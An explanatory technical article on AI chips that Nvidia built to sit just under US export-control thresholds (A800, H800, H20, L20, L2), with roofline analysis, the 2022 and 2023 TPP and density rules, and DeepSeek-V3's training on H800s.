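# AI Accelerators Designed to Meet Export Limits: What They Gave Up and How Useful They Stayed

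## What the export thresholds measure and what AI work needs from a chip

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needs a licence if its specifications reach certain numerical thresholds. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and its American rivals AMD and Intel responded with compliant chips, which are products for the Chinese market that fall just below those thresholds. Most are slower versions of chips that the same company sells elsewhere, and they are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022.

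The quantities that the export thresholds measured only partly overlap with those that limit AI work. How much usefulness a compliant chip lost depends on that overlap.

### The four resources of an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip whose main job is the matrix arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators descend from the graphics processor, or GPU.

Arithmetic speed is how many operations the chip can do per second. Makers quote it in trillions (TFLOPS for floating-point numbers, TOPS for integers), with a separate figure for each number format because the same chip processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Memory capacity is how many bytes the chip can hold in the memory attached to its processor. In data-center chips, this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor in the same package and runs several times faster than ordinary graphics memory. Memory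 bandwidth is how many bytes per second the processor can read from or write to this memory. Interconnect bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can exchange with other chips. Within a server, Nvidia's chips do this over NVLink, the company's own link.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 covers a module for purpose-built servers (SXM) and a card for ordinary server slots (PCIe).

| | H100 SXM | H100 PCIe |
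|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed | 989 TFLOPS | 757 TFLOPS |
| Dense 8-bit speed | 1,979 TFLOPS | 1,513 TFLOPS |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 350 W |

The datasheet lists arithmetic speeds twice as high as those in the table because it assumes sparsity, a technique in which developers set two of every four weights in a model to zero and the chip skips them. The table gives dense speeds, which assume no skipping and are the ones that matter for the export rules.

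### The roofline rule

To find out which resource holds a job back, engineers use the roofline model. It needs one fact about the job, its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Then:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, attainable speed rises in a straight line with intensity, then flattens where intensity equals peak speed divided by memory bandwidth. For the H100 SXM at 16 bits, that is 989 teraflops divided by 3.35 terabytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. Jobs below that intensity are memory-bound and would run no faster if the arithmetic units doubled in speed, while jobs above it are compute-bound and gain nothing from extra bandwidth.

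Patel and Singh (2026) base their review of the whole field, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, on this rule and conclude that the decisive constraint is memory rather than arithmetic. That seems right for generating text, but it is too sweeping for all AI work, since they themselves find that reading a prompt is compute-bound.

### Prefill, decode and the effect of batching

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt in one pass, a stage called prefill, and then produces its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Both stages use the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training, but they put very different loads on the chip.

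Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, which occupy 16 GB at 16 bits each. The H100 has to read all 16 GB to produce one token, which takes 4.8 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s. The arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations, which the H100 can do in 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for more than 99% of the step. The intensity is about 1 operation per byte, and the arithmetic units would need 295 to be fully busy.

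Prefill looks nothing like this. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens the chip still reads the weights about once, but it uses each weight 4,096 times. The arithmetic now takes 66 milliseconds and the reading still takes about 5. (These are all best cases, since real software reaches neither the peak speed nor the peak bandwidth.)

Operators can push decode some way towards the compute-bound side by batching, which means generating answers to many requests together so that one reading of the weights serves them all. In a primer for model developers, Nvidia gives the formulas. Multiplying a matrix of M tokens by K numbers with a weight matrix of K by N numbers takes 2 × M × N × K operations. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes per number, the chip moves 2 × (M × K + N × K + M × N) bytes to do it. Dividing operations by bytes gives

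arithmetic intensity = M / (1 + M/N + M/K)

When M is much smaller than N and K, the intensity is about M, the number of tokens in the batch. For a weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, one request gives an intensity of 1, a batch of 32 gives about 32, and a batch of 256 gives 241. The H100 reaches its corner at a batch of roughly 320.

Two things limit how much batching helps. One is the key-value cache, the stored results for earlier tokens that the model rereads for every new token. Each request has its own cache, so a larger batch means more cache to read, and batching does not raise the intensity of that part of the work. Patel and Singh put the cache of Llama 3 8B at 537 MB for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for one of 128,000.

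The other obstacle is memory capacity. An H100 holding 16 GB of weights has 64 GB left for caches, enough for 119 requests at the shorter context or 3 at the longer one, so the batch of 320 never fits. Suppose an operator runs 100 requests with 4,000 tokens of context each. Every step reads about 70 GB, which takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic on the weights takes less than 2 milliseconds. Batching raises output from about 200 tokens per second to about 4,800, but the chip is still memory-bound by a factor of more than ten.

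Model designers can change these numbers. Llama 3 uses a cache that several attention heads share. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and compressed the cache to about a tenth of the original design's size, according to Patel and Singh. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the amount of weight data the chip has to read by three quarters. Design choices can also make a model more dependent on memory bandwidth. Nvidia's primer includes an example of a layer whose weight matrix is only 512 numbers long on one side. On GB300, a much later Nvidia product, that layer stays memory-bound even with 16,384 tokens in the batch. Prefill is therefore compute-bound for most models, but not necessarily all.

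Mixture-of-experts models are harder to batch efficiently. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256, so an average expert sees one token in 32, and giving each expert a batch of 300 requires about 9,600 tokens in progress at once. No single chip has enough cache memory for that. Nvidia recommends spreading the experts over many chips, but tokens must then travel between chips at every layer, so decode also depends on the interconnect.

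### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. As in prefill, the chip processes thousands of tokens in parallel and reuses each weight many times, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit within one chip. But pretraining a large model takes too much arithmetic for one chip. Patel and Singh estimate 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Llama 3 70B, using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per training token. One H100 running at full dense 16-bit speed would need about 200 years. Two thousand would need 37 days if communication between them caused no delays.

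The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, more than one H100 can hold, and training needs several times that again for gradients (the corrections to be applied to the weights) and the running averages that smooth them. Developers therefore split the model across chips. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix, and the chips must add up their partial results many times per pass. In data parallelism, each group of chips trains on different text, and the groups average their gradients at every update. If the links are slow, the arithmetic units sit idle unless the software can give them other work during the communication. How much a cut in interconnect bandwidth slows training therefore depends on how much of the delay the software can hide.

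Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model generates answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Generating these answers, called rollouts, is ordinary decode, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth and capacity. Adjusting the weights is training, which depends heavily on arithmetic and links. Longer rollouts increase the share of time spent on decode, so when a model generates tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before it answers, decode takes up much of its training time. A chip that is poor at pretraining can therefore still do a good share of the work that developers count as training.

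### The test of October 2022

The first thresholds appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The Bureau is the office of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Its test had two conditions, and a chip came under control only if it met both:

- an interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s or more, adding up both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs;
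- a score of 4,800 or more when one multiplies the operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation.

A year later the Bureau named that score total processing performance, or TPP. Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale, so a chip reaches 4,800 with either 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits or 600 TOPS at 8 bits. If a chip supports several formats, its highest score counts. The speeds are the manufacturer's advertised theoretical peaks for dense arithmetic.

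The H100 SXM exceeded both limits by a wide margin. The slower PCIe card also exceeded both. Its NVLink connection alone provides exactly the 600 GB/s limit, and its server slot adds another 128 GB/s.

The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a maker could avoid it by lowering either arithmetic speed or link speed. A chip with the H100's full arithmetic speed needed no licence under this entry if its links ran below 600 GB/s. A slowdown that programming could reverse did not count, because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate.

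The interconnect condition excludes memory bandwidth, which matters a good deal for decode. It counts transfers to and from chips "other than volatile memories", and HBM is volatile memory. The H100's 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than five times the 600 GB/s limit, therefore did not count. Memory capacity did not count either.

### The test of October 2023

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the covered chips. The new test dropped the interconnect condition, so slower links could no longer exempt a chip from control. One reply to a commenter in the same document states that the Bureau "retains this parameter", but the control text contains no such condition, and both the National Law Review and Baker McKenzie describe it as removed.

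The formula for TPP became:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Datasheets count each of these as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the advertised dense speed needs no further doubling in the formula. The bit length is now that of the longest input to the multiplication, while the 2022 text also counted the output.

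For the H100 SXM, 989 TFLOPS × 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,824. The 8-bit formats give practically the same result because they halve the bit length and double the speed. At 64 bits, the format used in much scientific computing, the chip reaches 67 TFLOPS and scores 4,288, which is below the 4,800 threshold but isn't the score that counts.

The Bureau replaced the interconnect condition with performance density, which is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies made on processes with non-planar transistors count, which in practice means advanced processes, so a maker cannot lower the figure by adding cheap, older silicon to the package. TechPowerUp's hardware database entry *NVIDIA GH100* lists the H100's die area as 814 mm², which gives the chip a performance density of 15,824 / 814, or about 19.4.

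The two numbers together place a data-center chip bound for China in one of these tiers:

| TPP | Performance density | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
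| 2,400 to under 4,800 | under 1.6 | Outside this control |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | under 3.2 | Outside this control |
| under 1,600 | any | Outside this control |

The control exempts gaming cards and other chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, as long as their TPP is below 4,800.

The Bureau added density because buyers could otherwise avoid a per-chip limit by purchasing many small chips instead of one large one. If an H100 were cut into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 limit. But each would still need a licence, because speed and area shrink together and the density stays at 19.4. If the same chip were cut into ten, each part would have a TPP of 1,582, below the 1,600 floor for the density test. Buyers could therefore still avoid the limit with very small chips, but replacing one H100 would take ten packages and a great deal of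 traffic between them.

The density thresholds also allow a chip more performance if it has more silicon area. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 can stay outside the control entirely, but only if it spreads that performance over 3,000 mm² of advanced logic, more than three and a half times the area of the H100. A single die of the H100's size is limited to a TPP just under 2,400. Its density is then 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold, but any higher TPP would put the chip in the tier that requires notice. A TPP of 2,400 is 15% of the uncapped H100's and corresponds to 150 TFLOPS at 16 bits.

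Neither the 2022 test nor the 2023 test limited memory, and the United States restricted memory bandwidth only in 2025. An imaginary chip with the memory of an H100 but only 150 TFLOPS, less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, has its roofline corner at 45 operations per byte instead of 295. It takes about 440 milliseconds to prefill the 4,096-token prompt on Llama 3 8B, compared with 66 on the H100. Each decode step for the 100 requests needs roughly 11 milliseconds of arithmetic on the imaginary chip, but reading the weights and caches takes 21 milliseconds on either chip, so by the roofline rule both generate text at the same speed.

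## The A800 and H800: full arithmetic speed with slower links

The October 2022 test controlled only chips that reached both the arithmetic limit and the link-speed limit, so Nvidia could keep selling chips with full arithmetic speed in China by slowing their links. Its A800 is an A100, Nvidia's main data-center chip before the H100, with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800 is an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s.

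The control on chips took effect on 21 October 2022. On 7 November, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering the A800, which Chinese computer sellers were already advertising, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). Fortune (2023) put the revenue at stake at hundreds of millions of dollars. In a statement that Tech Monitor printed, Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, which mattered because the rule did not count a slowdown that could be reversed.

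### What the two chips kept

According to Lenovo Press's product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, the A800 differs from the A100 only in NVLink speed. Like the H100, the H800 came as an SXM module and as a PCIe card.

| | A100 SXM | A800 SXM | H100 SXM | H800 SXM | H800 PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 | 757 |
| Speed × bit length (limit 4,800) | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,824 | 15,824 | 12,112 |
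| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.04 | 2.04 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 | 400 |
| Server slot (GB/s) | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Links in total (limit 600) | 664 | 464 | 1,028 | 528 | 528 |

Because the server slot counted towards the limit and used up 128 GB/s of it, the H800's NVLink had to stay below 472 GB/s.

Nvidia had more choice with the A100 than with the H100. Counting only the bit length of inputs, the A100 is just 4% over the arithmetic limit of 4,800, so a slight slowdown might have been enough. This is less certain because the 2022 rule also counted the bit length of outputs. To get the H100 under the limit, Nvidia would have had to cut its arithmetic speed by 70%.

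DeepSeek's measurements confirm that the H800 module kept the H100's full arithmetic speed. The company's engineers report that 432 TFLOPS is 43.7% of the chip's 16-bit peak, which puts the peak at 988 TFLOPS, practically the same as the H100's.

Anyone comparing H800 benchmarks needs to know whether they were run on the module or the card. The module has two thirds more memory bandwidth, so a decode step that is limited by memory takes about 1.7 times as long on the card. Export rules did not cause this difference, since the two versions of the H100 differ in the same way. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) covers the card and reports memory throughput at 91% of the theoretical rate, about the same share as on an A100.

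The H800 also lost the fast 64-bit arithmetic that much scientific computing needs. A specification sheet from the reseller Integral System lists 0.8 TFLOPS at 64 bits for the H800 card and 24 for the H100 card, or 51 using the H100's matrix units. In the 2024 benchmarks, each core of the H800 card performed two 64-bit additions per clock cycle, no more than the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

AI developers hardly needed the 64-bit arithmetic that was cut. DeepSeek trained on its H800s using 8-, 16- and 32-bit numbers. Nvidia later removed most of the 64-bit arithmetic from the B300, an AI chip that wasn't designed to meet export limits. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) puts the 64-bit speed of the B300's matrix units at about 1.2 TFLOPS, compared with 67 for the H100.

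Nvidia's reason for cutting the H800's 64-bit speed is less clear. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the cut to regulatory compliance, but the slower links already exempted the chip from the 2022 test. Nvidia may have been responding to a separate control in the same rules, on items bound for Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer partly by 64-bit speed, with a threshold of 100 petaflops in a space about the size of a machine hall. About 1,500 H100s would reach that threshold. This explanation is only a guess, though, because the A800 kept its full 64-bit speed.

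### What slower links cost: a worked example

The NVLink cut matters most in tensor parallelism, where the chips keep having to add up their partial results, an operation called an all-reduce. Suppose eight chips in one server share a layer that is 8,192 numbers wide and process 8,192 tokens at once, with 16-bit numbers and arithmetic at half of peak speed. A standard layer has about 12 × width² weights, here 805 million, and needs two operations per weight per token:

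arithmetic time = 2 × 805 million × 8,192 / (8 chips × 494 TFLOPS) ≈ 3.3 ms

(This leaves out the comparison of tokens with one another in the attention step, which would add a little.) The partial results for all the tokens take up 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 134 MB. In the common ring method, each of n chips sends 2 × (n − 1)/n times that amount per all-reduce, which for eight chips is 235 MB. A layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass, so each chip sends 470 MB. NVLink's advertised speed counts both directions, and a chip can therefore send at 450 GB/s on the H100 and 200 GB/s on the H800:

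communication time on the H100 = 470 MB / 450 GB/s ≈ 1.0 ms

communication time on the H800 = 470 MB / 200 GB/s ≈ 2.35 ms

If the chips do nothing else while they communicate, the layer takes about 4.4 ms on the H100 and 5.7 ms on the H800, or 30% longer. Real links are slower than their rated speeds. Zhao and colleagues get about 160 GB/s out of the H800's 200, and if the H100 loses the same fraction, the gap grows to 35%. The backward pass of training narrows the gap because it involves twice as much arithmetic for the same communication. Over a whole training step, the H800 takes about 22% longer.

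The same calculation gives the A800 a loss of only 6%. Its links run at the same speed as the H800's, but its arithmetic takes three times as long, so communication takes up a smaller share of the total time.

### Overlap and a different split

These losses assume that arithmetic and communication do not overlap. In the example, communication on the H800 still takes less time than arithmetic, so if software ran both at the same time, the layer would take 3.3 ms on either chip. Overlapping even half of the communication with arithmetic would cut the 30% loss to 17%. This overlap takes some work to arrange because the next step of the calculation depends on the result of the all-reduce. A common solution is to divide the tokens into two batches and compute on one while the chips exchange results for the other.

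Overlap works best with wide models, because arithmetic grows with the square of the width while communication grows only in proportion to it. When eight chips run at half of their peak speed, H800s can hide all their communication only if the model is more than about 5,800 numbers wide, compared with about 2,600 for H100s.

Developers can also split each layer across fewer chips, so that each chip does more arithmetic per layer and sends slightly less data. With no overlap, the forward pass comes out as follows.

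| Chips sharing a layer | Arithmetic | Communication, H100 | Communication, H800 | Extra time on the H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.3 ms | 1.0 ms | 2.35 ms | 30% |
| 4 | 6.7 ms | 0.9 ms | 2.0 ms | 15% |
| 2 | 13.3 ms | 0.6 ms | 1.3 ms | 5% |
| 1 | 26.7 ms | none | none | none |

A chip that holds a larger part of each layer has memory for fewer layers. Pipeline parallelism gets around this limit by giving each chip or group of chips a few whole layers and passing the tokens from one to the next. If each chip held ten layers from the example, it would compute for 267 ms and then send 134 MB, which takes 0.3 ms on the H100 and 0.7 ms on the H800, so the NVLink cut would add almost no time. However, pipelines have idle periods, called bubbles, at the start and end of each training step, when some chips are waiting for work to reach them.

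### DeepSeek-V3

The best-documented use of the H800 is the training of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are used for each token. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, eight to a server. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, including 2.664 million for pretraining, or about 54 days on the full cluster. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and test runs.

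A model of this kind needs fast links. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so in every layer the cluster had to send each token to its eight experts and collect the results. Communication took about as long as computation, so running them one after the other would have left the chips idle about half the time.

DeepSeek's first adaptation was to train without tensor parallelism because, according to Zhao and colleagues, it was inefficient over the H800's slower NVLink. The company used a 16-stage pipeline instead. To fit the model into memory without slicing the layers, its engineers stored some intermediate results in 8 bits, recalculated others when needed, and kept a running average of the weights in the server's main memory.

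DeepSeek-AI also wrote a new pipeline schedule, DualPipe, which feeds small batches of text into the pipeline from both ends. Each chip usually has a forward and a backward calculation to do at once, so it can compute for one while it communicates for the other. DeepSeek-AI reports that nearly all the communication between experts took place during computation. The schedule requires each chip to keep two copies of its share of the weights.

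Another change, this one to the model itself, limits the router, the part that picks experts for each token, to experts on at most four servers. Each server holds 32 of a layer's experts. A chip sends the token once to each chosen server over InfiniBand, the network between servers, and NVLink then carries it to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Without the limit, a token could need eight trips over the network instead of four. The limit also means that the router cannot always choose the eight experts with the highest scores.

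DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit format instead of 16-bit, which cut the traffic to and from the experts by a quarter. The results came back in 16-bit format to preserve accuracy.

### What the adaptations cost

DeepSeek-AI assigned 20 of the H800's 132 cores to communication, which left the matrix units in those cores idle and gave up 15% of the chip's arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues measured pipeline bubbles of 2.06 seconds in each 19.9-second training step, or 10% of the time. Together, these losses left about 76% of the chip's potential arithmetic.

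The slow NVLink was probably responsible for only a small part of this. Owners of H100s also use pipelines for large models, and their chips also have to move data between servers. DeepSeek-AI's account of the routing suggests that the bottleneck was the InfiniBand network between servers, not NVLink. An H800 could send or receive about 50 GB/s over InfiniBand and 160 GB/s over NVLink, so in the time a token took to reach a server, NVLink could deliver it to 3.2 experts there. A token that went to eight experts on four servers needed only two deliveries per server, which left more than a third of NVLink's capacity unused.

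The export rule had not slowed the network between servers. Servers with uncapped H100s commonly have the same eight 400-gigabit network cards that Zhao and colleagues present as compensation for the H800's weaker NVLink. DeepSeek would probably have gained little by running this exact design on H100s, but they would have allowed a wider choice of designs, including tensor parallelism within a server.

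The chips reached 432 TFLOPS, or 43.7% of their 16-bit peak. Excluding attention operations that the model can skip lowers the figures to 385 TFLOPS and 38.9%. These percentages somewhat overstate how fully the chips were used, since most of the matrix arithmetic ran in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. Some of the shortfall arose because the H800, like the H100, adds up 8-bit products with too little precision, and DeepSeek had to move partial sums out of the matrix units to correct for it.

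No one has published a training run of DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, so the nearest comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million H800-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta needed for a model of similar or lower quality. Most of that elevenfold gap comes from how much computation each model requires. By Zhao and colleagues' count, training takes 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model, which uses all its weights for every token. Since both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, these counts imply an average of roughly 330 TFLOPS for each of Meta's H100s and 385 for each of DeepSeek's H800s. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic and Meta's total may include time lost to failures. Still, it gives no sign that slower links reduced the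 H800's performance by anything close to 30%.

The engineering effort is harder to price, and the $5.576 million covers none of it. DeepSeek wrote its own training framework from scratch. For the communication code, its engineers used PTX, the low-level instruction language of Nvidia's chips, and tuned the size of each transfer so that communication would not disturb the calculations running beside it. They designed this code together with the model's router and the layout of the network, so some of the work would have to be redone for another cluster or model. But DeepSeek has since released its communication library, DeepEP, which other H800 owners can use as a starting point.

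Zhao and colleagues clearly see the lost cores as a drawback, since they ask chipmakers to move communication onto separate hardware. They also report that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, said the company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips" rather than money. For DeepSeek, the number of chips it could get seems to have mattered more than the speed of the links between them.

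### Serving models on the H800

Inference suffers less from the NVLink cut than training with tensor parallelism does. Suppose one server with eight H800 modules runs Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba that is 8,192 numbers wide and has 80 layers. For 100 requests with 4,000 tokens of context each, every decode step reads about 34 GB of weights and cache per chip, which takes 10.3 ms on either chip. The all-reduces add 1.0 ms on the H100 and 2.3 ms on the H800, so the step takes 11% longer without overlap. (Each exchange also has a fixed delay of a few microseconds, which is much the same on both chips and makes the relative difference a little smaller.)

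DeepSeek serves its own models on far larger groups of H800s. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes groups of 32 chips for prefill and 144 for decode. Each prefill chip processes 4,026 new tokens per second, and each decode chip produces 1,850.

Here too the network between servers sets the limit. Zhao and colleagues calculate the best possible decode speed for a system in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes out to nine experts in 8 bits, comes back in 16, and is about 7,000 numbers wide:

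communication time = (1 + 2 bytes) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

With two batches alternating through 61 layers, that adds up to 14.8 ms per token, or 67 tokens per second for each user. NVLink speed does not appear in the formula, so an H100 cluster with the same network cards would have the same maximum speed. The same formula gives about 1,200 tokens per second for Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips at 900 GB/s in each direction, but this figure is theoretical and nobody has tested it.

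### The end of the route

The A800 and H800 stayed on sale for about a year, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced the end of the interconnect condition. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials told reporters that the new performance density threshold would cover both chips. Without the interconnect condition, the old arithmetic limit of 4,800 would have covered them too, since the A800 scored 4,992 and the H800 scored 15,824. Lenovo Press marked the A800 as withdrawn on 26 October. The new rule did not affect chips already in China, and DeepSeek-AI published its report on V3 more than a year later.

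## The H20, L20 and L2: three designs placed just under the 2023 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the new rule on 25 October 2023. By 9 November, Nvidia had samples of three chips to replace the A800 and H800 in China, the H20, L20 and L2, according to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023). The article described the company as "perfectly straddling the line on peak performance and performance density". But Nvidia had almost nothing to sell at the top end of the Chinese market for about four months, and the H20 then arrived in small batches, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans*.

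The samples probably came so early because none of the three chips needed a new die. The H20 belongs to the Hopper generation, like the H100, and comes as a module for servers that hold eight of them. The L20 and L2 are cards for ordinary server slots and belong to the Ada Lovelace generation, whose dies Nvidia also uses in gaming cards.

| | H100 SXM | H20 | L20 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 989 | 148 | 119.5 | 96.5 |
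| Dense 8-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 1,979 | 296 | 239 | 193 |
| Memory type | HBM3 | HBM3 | GDDR6 | GDDR6 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 96 | 48 | 24 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 0.864 | 0.3 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | none | none |
| Server slot (GB/s) | 128 | 128 | 64 | 64 |
| Maximum power (W) | 700 | 400 | 275 | not stated |
| Die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 | 608.4 | 294.5 |

An official H20 datasheet is hard to find. A prospective buyer who asked for one on Nvidia's developer forum (*Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*) was told to contact the sales team. Tom's Hardware took its figures for the three chips from the website of Vipera, a reseller. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the H20 clusters of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and the H20 specifications it lists match Vipera's on speed, memory and NVLink.

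The figures for the L20 and L2 are less certain. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* identifies the L20's die as the AD102, but lists the smaller AD104 only as the expected die for the L2. The areas of both dies come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Ada Lovelace and GeForce RTX 40-Series*.

### A different limit for each die

The 2023 test combines TPP with performance density, so the highest TPP a chip can have without a licence or a notice to the Bureau depends on its die size. The thresholds for dies of up to 1,500 mm² are as follows.

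| Die area | Highest TPP outside the control | Chip in this range |
|---|---|---|
| up to 500 mm² | just under 1,600 | L2 |
| 500 to 750 mm² | just under 3.2 × die area | L20 |
| 750 to 1,500 mm² | just under 2,400 | H20 |

Nvidia used one die from each range and set the speed of each chip just below the maximum for its die.

| | TPP | Performance density | Maximum TPP for this die | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
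| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2,368 / 814 = 2.91 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 119.5 × 16 = 1,912 | 1,912 / 608.4 = 3.14 | 3.2 × 608.4 = 1,947 | 1.8% |
| L2 | 96.5 × 16 = 1,544 | 1,544 / 294.5 = 5.24 | 1,600 | 3.5% |

The TPP limit of 2,400 constrains the H20 more tightly than the density limit of 3.2, which would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600.

The L20 is just under the density limit instead. Guru3D wrongly ties it to the TPP limit of 4,800. A chip with the L20's die and a TPP just under 4,800 would have a density of 7.9 and need a licence.

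The L2's performance density is far above the 3.2 limit, so the chip avoids the control only by staying below a TPP of 1,600, where density no longer counts. Uncertainty about its die area therefore does not affect whether it is controlled.

The 8-bit speeds give the same TPP as the 16-bit speeds on all three chips. Nvidia also had to cut the H20's 64-bit speed, because the rule uses the format with the highest TPP and the H100's 64-bit TPP of 4,288 is over the limit. The H20 has 1 TFLOPS at 64 bits, although the rule would have allowed more than 37.

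### Why idle silicon helps

The H20 does less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic on a die of the same size, which is how it passes the density test. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts "all die area of logic dies" made on advanced processes, with no exception for circuits the maker has switched off. Disabling part of a chip therefore lowers its TPP without reducing its area.

According to Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, 78 of the 144 cores on the H20's die are active, compared with 132 on the H100 module. If the rule had counted only the working cores' share of the die, about 441 mm², the H20's density would have been 5.4 and Nvidia would have had to notify the Bureau before selling it. (This is a crude estimate, since part of the die is not cores at all.)

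Disabled cores explain only some of the lost speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gives the formula for a chip's peak:

peak speed = number of cores × operations per core per clock cycle × clock frequency

The H100's 16-bit speed is 132 cores × 4,096 operations per core per cycle × 1.83 GHz, or 989 TFLOPS. With the H20's 78 cores, the same formula gives 585 TFLOPS, about four times the H20's actual speed. Nvidia must therefore have slowed the matrix arithmetic in the remaining cores as well.

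A smaller die with only the circuits that the H20 needs would be cheaper to make, but it would fail the density test, because a chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs at least 740 mm² of logic to keep its density below 3.2. The L20 would also fail on Nvidia's next smaller Ada die, the 378.6 mm² AD103, where its speed would give a density of 5.05 and the chip would require notice.

As the Bureau intended, the density limit kept Nvidia from selling the same performance on small, cheap dies. Each H20 uses as much advanced silicon as an H100, and Nvidia could have sold that die as an H100 unless it had too many defective cores. But the limit did not restrict what Nvidia put around the die.

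### What the H20 gave up and what it kept

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but 20% more memory and 19% more memory bandwidth. The extra memory seems to come from one more stack of HBM. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) notes that the H100 has five stacks and the later H200 has six. The H100's five stacks provide 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s, or 16 GB and 0.67 TB/s each. Six would provide 96 GB and 4.02 TB/s, almost exactly the H20's figures.

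Nvidia could add memory freely because memory affects neither TPP nor density. One version of the H20 has 141 GB, the capacity Patel and Singh list for the H200. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes an operator that uses the 141 GB version for decode and the 96 GB version for prefill, and reports that H20s are still widely used.

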